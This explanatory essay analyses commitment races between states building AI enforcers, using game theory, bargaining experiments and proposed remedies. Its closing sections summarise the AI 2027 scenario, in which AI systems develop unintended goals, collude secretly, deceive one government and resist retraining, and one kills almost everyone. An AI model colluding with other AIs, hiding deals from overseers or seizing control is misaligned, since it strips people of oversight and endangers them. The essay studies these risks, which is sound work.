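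The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can divide the same quota differently. Suppose two states are dividing 90,000 chips. State A could use all of them, but B has enough electricity for only 45,000. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two states' gains, which gives each state 45,000 chips. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each state the same fraction of the most it could gain, in this case two-thirds, so A gets 60,000 and B gets 30,000. If A commits its enforcer to securing 60,000 chips and B commits its own to securing 45,000, the two commitments exceed the quota by 15,000, even though neither state thinks it is asking for more than its fair share.

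Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rather rare among people today. He replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, and could convince others of it more easily than a person could. Some AGIs might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to worry about their reputations. And people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no authority above them. He illustrates the danger with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

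He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. For one thing, governments are not consequentialists in his sense. They remember insults and sometimes fight over them at a loss, which makes them harder to bully. But this doesn't make collisions less likely, and a government too proud to yield may make them more likely.

### The installation game

Suppose two states, A and B, can each install an enforcer that applies that state's rules. If only one does, it gains a little because the rules favour it, and the other loses. If both do, the enforcers attack each other's data centres. The table gives A's payoff first and then B's.

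| | B waits | B installs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A installs | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A moves first and B can see A's move, A installs. B then gets 1 if it waits and −10 if it installs, so it waits. Together they get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both waited, but A gets 4 instead of 3.

This understates A's motive to hurry. If A holds back, B will install, because B prefers 4 to 3, and A will get 1. So A is really choosing between 4 and 1. A government that would be content with mutual restraint still has to race if it expects its rival to install.

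When neither state can see what the other is doing, the game has two stable outcomes. In each, one state installs and the other waits, but nothing in the game determines which state waits. In a third equilibrium, both states leave the decision to chance. Let *p* be the probability that the other state installs. Installing is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*, or 4 − 14*p*, and waiting is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/12. If each state installs with that probability, they collide on average once in 144 times.

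Governments don't make such decisions by lottery, but 1/12 is also the threshold for a deliberate choice. A state does better to install if it thinks its rival's chance of installing is below 1/12, and to wait if it thinks the chance is higher. Two governments that are each 95% sure the other won't install will therefore both install, because the remaining 5% is below the threshold.

If each state's payoff from a clash is −2, installing is worth 4 − 6*p*, and the equilibrium probability rises to 1/4. The states now collide one time in 16, nine times as often as before. Each state's average payoff falls from 2.83 to 2.5, even though the clash is much milder, because both states take the risk more often.

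Slow verification makes collisions more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two states are each due to finish an enforcer on a random day in the same 100-day period, and each would stop if it learned that the other had finished first. If verification takes one day, they collide about 2% of the time. If it takes 30 days, they collide 51% of the time.

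### Results from bargaining theory

Economists have studied similar collisions since Schelling's 1956 essay. In their models, two bargainers divide a sum of money, and each can bind itself to refuse anything less than a certain share. If the two shares add up to more than the whole sum, they reach no deal.

The outcome depends heavily on whether a bargainer can back down, according to the review in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025). In Abhinay Muthoo's models, both sides know exactly what each would lose by backing down. They always reach a deal, and commitments affect only how they divide the money. Vincent Crawford (1982) instead assumed that this loss is uncertain and that neither side can observe the other's. A bargainer may then make an aggressive demand, hoping to be stuck with it while the other side can still give way. If both end up stuck, they lose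 a deal that each would have preferred.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) assumed that trying to make a commitment costs a little, that the attempt succeeds with a known probability *q*, and that either bargainer may wait instead. They eliminated strategies that a rational bargainer would never use. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain: the first bargainer gets everything, the second gets everything, or conflict is highly likely. If attempts sometimes fail, the only remaining outcome is that both try to claim the whole sum, and they clash with probability *q*². At a 90% success rate, they clash 81% of the time.

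Rival commitments can collide because a bargainer that waits gets nothing if the other side's attempt to commit succeeds, so it loses hardly anything more by making its own attempt. If the other side's attempt fails, its own may win everything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that these clashes may be unavoidable when the two sides can commit only before negotiations begin and their attempts may fail.

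A pair of AI enforcers might meet both conditions, since states would have to design them in advance and could not be sure they would work. But in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, conflict is hardly worse than complete surrender. In the installation game, conflict is far worse (−10, against 1 for surrender), so a state that expects its rival to install should give way. Their result is therefore most relevant to governments that would see life under a rival's enforcer as no better than war.

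People in experiments collide much less than this theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Germany to divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. One student proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, responders could first bind themselves irrevocably to a minimum share. In another, both students could do so at the same time.

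Responders should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would have got only 2 by refusing, but they demanded about 6.4 on average, and most often exactly half. When both students could commit, demands clustered even more closely around an equal split, and by the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal. In a third version, without commitments, disagreements remained common.

The experiment suggests that simultaneous commitments are fairly safe when everyone can see the same fair division. The students had one obvious fair division and 16 rounds in which to learn. States dividing 90,000 chips might have two obvious fair divisions, and they might not survive a first collision to learn from it.

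### Attacks before activation

A state that is well ahead in the race still has to get through the period before its enforcer works. A rival that objects has its best chance to stop the enforcer during that period, because any attack after activation would provoke a response that nobody can call off.

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell starts by asking why states fight when war is costly and both sides would have done better to settle beforehand. Research has concentrated on two obstacles to settlement: each side has private information, and the sides may be unable to bind themselves to a deal. Shifts in power make binding deals especially difficult. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but once it is stronger, nothing forces it to keep the promise. The rival may therefore prefer to fight before the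 other state gains strength.

In the installation game, suppose A announces that it will switch on an enforcer next year. B gets 3 if it prevents this and 1 if it doesn't. An attack that works 70% of the time raises B's average payoff from 1 to 2.4, so B will attack if the attack costs it less than 1.4. A can't compensate B enough to win its consent, because A gains only 1 from the enforcer and B loses 2. To get B's consent, A would have to change the rules so that B lost less.

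B also has to believe that those rules will last. If A can rewrite them after activation, B has to consider the harshest rules A might ever adopt. If nobody can change them, B can inspect them beforehand and judge the enforcer by them. Irrevocability might therefore reassure B, as long as the rules are acceptable. If they aren't, it would make B more desperate, because its last chance to do anything about them would be before activation.

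Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar fear in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In late 2027, China increasingly fears that the United States will gain an insurmountable lead. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't secure a slowdown. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would expect sabotage earlier. A state secretly building an AI to police everyone else would look much like a state making a bid for dominance.

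Keeping an enforcer secret reduces the risk that rivals will attack it, but the enforcer can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, and a rival may be secretly building one too. Announcing it long before activation gives rivals time to attack it, but waiting until activation leaves them no time to cancel their own.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the trap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet a rival that seems committed. In his example, two players divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. He considers $5 each fair, so if the other player demands $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so the demand would gain nothing, however early it was made.

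The same policy can apply to the installation game. Suppose B responds to A's enforcer by installing its own with probability *z*. A's payoff from installing first is then 4 × (1 − *z*) − 10 × *z*, which is below 3 if *z* is more than 1/14. A roughly 7% chance of a collision would therefore remove the advantage of going first.

But A must believe that B would take this 7% risk. Once A has installed its enforcer, B gets 1 by giving in but only about 0.2 on average by taking the risk. A government that might not enforce a treaty against a nuclear power could hardly convince anyone that it would accept a 7% chance of disaster as a matter of principle. B might therefore face the same need to bind itself in advance that started the race.

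Yudkowsky's policy also doesn't settle sincere disagreements about what is fair. State B, which believes each side should get 45,000 chips, would accept A's demand for 60,000 with a probability just under 75%. A would therefore gain nothing by exaggerating its claim, but if it sincerely believes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair, negotiations would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Kokotajlo has replied that truly rational agents will probably handle these situations well, but that he isn't confident the first AGIs will be like that. Under standard accounts of rationality, agents make the best response to whatever others do, which makes them easy to exploit. Other researchers have worked on the problem for years without finding a way to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning beyond particular games. Some also point out that a rival may already have bound itself to be unfair, for reasons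 that made sense at the time, and may no longer respond to incentives.

Still, Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic. The more an agent expects others to resist bullying, the less reason it has to bully them, and agents might learn from the norms humans have developed for living together. He also suggests that AGIs could postpone thinking about hostile rivals until they have found good bargaining methods.

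The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that neither side needs to hurry to commit, because each can avoid learning about the other's commitment until it has made its own. The post also proposes that each side punish an excessive demand only in proportion, so that small misjudgements don't cause a disaster. In its example, both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5 points for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%, so both end up with 47%.

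The losses grow quickly under this rule. If both sides demanded 55%, each would be left with 35%, and if both demanded 60%, each would get 20%. Proportional punishment also needs something divisible, such as a quota of chips, so it does not work when each side's first demand is that the other have no enforcer.

Three days after expressing 75% confidence in the solution, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. One side might benefit from making an exception for any opponent who had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Extreme demands would then sometimes succeed, and the race could start again.

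### Delays and conditional commitments

Another remedy is a delay before any commitment becomes binding. A protocol called Boomerang is named after a thrown-out steering wheel that comes back, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. Everyone registers commitments with a trusted body, which records their order of arrival. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and before that period ends its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The party that registered second may make its decision depend on the first party's, but the first party may not make its decision depend on the second's.

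Suppose A registers an enforcer on Monday and B registers an incompatible one on Tuesday, before hearing about A's. Without a delay, the two enforcers would collide. Under the protocol, B can submit the decision "withdraw if A does not", and A knows that B has this option. A keeps its enforcer and gets 4, while B withdraws and gets 1.

They could do better still if the protocol allowed them to bargain. B could offer A 1.5 to withdraw. If both then waited, A would have 4.5 and B 1.5, so each would be 0.5 better off than if A kept its enforcer. A later version of the protocol allows this by letting A make its withdrawal depend on B's payment.

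States would still race to register first, although they would no longer need to finish the enforcer first. The larger problem is that registration works only if states make no commitments outside the registry. An international body could list every declared enforcer, but it could not stop a government from secretly building another and revealing it once it was irrevocable. The delay would also give B a good opportunity to attack A's enforcer, since everyone would know that it was not yet active.

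Without a central body, states could make their commitments conditional on one another. State A could install an enforcer that stands down if State B has an incompatible one. If both states did this, their enforcers would not collide. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that each side may fear being exploited. If B knows that A's enforcer will stand down, B can install one that won't. A may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

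A condition that threatens retaliation is harder to exploit. B could build an enforcer that stays off unless A's is switched on. Installing would then give A −10 instead of 4, so A waits. If both states build enforcers with this condition, each gets 3 and neither gains by moving first. This arrangement resembles CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

However, a false report that A has switched on its enforcer would activate B's, which would then activate A's. If the chance of this is *f*, each state's average payoff is 3 − 13*f*. If *f* is above about 1.3%, they would do better to leave installation to chance, which gives each of them 2.83. The arrangement also requires each state to build an enforcer and keep it ready, which might alarm the other state more than having no enforcer would.

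### Making collisions less harmful

If states can't prevent every collision, they might limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change to how parties negotiate that makes all of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now has a research programme on it. Its main attraction is that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before and change only what happens if those demands clash.

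One method is a renegotiation program. It makes its original demands, but if these lead to conflict with an opponent that also uses such a program, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the opponent has proposed the same one. It carries out its original strategy against any other opponent. Two AI enforcers could follow this method by locking the chips they disagreed about instead of destroying each other's data centres. Neither state would have to give up its rules in advance.

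Another method is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a substitute target that it cares about when bargaining. Suppose a government instructed its negotiating AI to concede as readily to threats against an empty data centre as to threats against the national power grid. A rival would get the same concessions by threatening the data centre, and that threat might be easier to carry out. If negotiations failed and the rival carried out its threat, it would hit the data centre and leave the grid intact.

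These methods leave everyone better off only if the parties don't respond by making higher demands. Suppose a renegotiation program in the installation game reduces the loss from a clash from 10 to 2. If each state continues to install with probability 1/12, its average payoff rises slightly, from 2.83 to 2.89. But if each reconsiders and installs with probability 1/4, the average falls to 2.5, leaving both states worse off than they were without the program.

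A more generous program could make this worse. The Center describes a result from DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) in which no party ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the installation game, conceding is worth 1. If a clash were also worth 1, installing would never be worse than waiting and would usually be better. Both states would install, and each would get 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

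The Center recognises this danger and expects parties to join such a scheme only if doing so doesn't encourage their opponents to demand more. How to guarantee this is still an open question. States could, for example, fix their demands before they know whether their rival will take part, so that they still have to worry about the full damage from a clash. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use if several are available.

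Timing is another difficulty, particularly for irrevocable enforcers. The Center worries that AI systems or their developers will accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements before they understand them. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An enforcer whose rules nobody can change would need a procedure for making clashes less harmful from the start, and its rivals' enforcers would need a compatible one. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, so states could not simply leave the design to AI.

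### One enforcer for both sides

The simplest way to avoid a collision between two enforcers is to build only one. If rivals design it together, neither has to fear being second, and they can settle disagreements about its rules before they activate it. They could also switch it on gradually, so that neither gains a temporary advantage.

The best-known example is Consensus-1, a treaty AI that appears in both endings of the scenario *AI 2027*. In the ending where the United States races ahead, its superintelligence, Agent-5, and China's, DeepCent-2, have each developed goals their makers didn't intend. After a dangerous arms build-up, the two AIs propose in 2029 that a single successor replace them both, officially to help America, China and everyone else flourish. The AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as both countries replace their chips.

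The agreement prevents a war between the two AIs. But it is a compromise between their goals, and Consensus-1 inherits those goals instead of the ones the governments thought they had agreed on. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when people have come to trust it, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the United States slows down to solve its alignment problems. Its AI, Safer-4, is loyal to the small committee that controls it, while DeepCent-2 is secretly disloyal to China. DeepCent-2 offers to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs then write a public treaty that gives both countries most of what they want, as a cover for their private deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public treaty.

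Consensus-1's main task in this ending is to enforce the treaty, which takes priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries install new chips that can run only AI that complies with the treaty, and they do so at the same pace so that neither could gain by pulling out halfway. The treaty doesn't depend on finding every old chip. Once a large majority of chips in both countries run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat its own machines in something like a civil war.

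The replacement averts a war, and people in both countries welcome the treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. Many countries then join a world government that the United States obviously controls. The Chinese leaders had accepted Consensus-1 as a neutral guarantee and could not know that it also enforced an agreement to betray them.

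Both endings therefore solve the problem of rival commitments, but the governments rely on AI systems they can't check to design the solution. Leskelä argues that joint construction would make it hard for any single party to bias the result in secret. That works only if the designers really represent the parties. The scenario is fiction, so it is little evidence of how likely such a betrayal is, but it shows that governments can monitor chips closely without learning what an AI will do with them.

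A joint enforcer can still be worthwhile if the risk of corruption is low enough. Suppose each state gets 3 if neither installs anything, 5 from a joint enforcer, because it also deters everyone else, and −10 if someone has corrupted it. The joint enforcer is then the better choice only if each state puts the chance of corruption below about 13%. China's leaders in the scenario would presumably have mistakenly put it much lower.

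*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its creators stress that they were not recommending either ending. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out what the group thinks should happen instead. In it, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls a joint AI regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the two countries verify each other's compliance and spend a cautious decade working on alignment while "keeping the whole thing reversible". Reversibility leaves each government less certain that the other will stay bound. But if the Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* had kept the power to switch Consensus-1 off, they might have had a chance to use it once the protests began.
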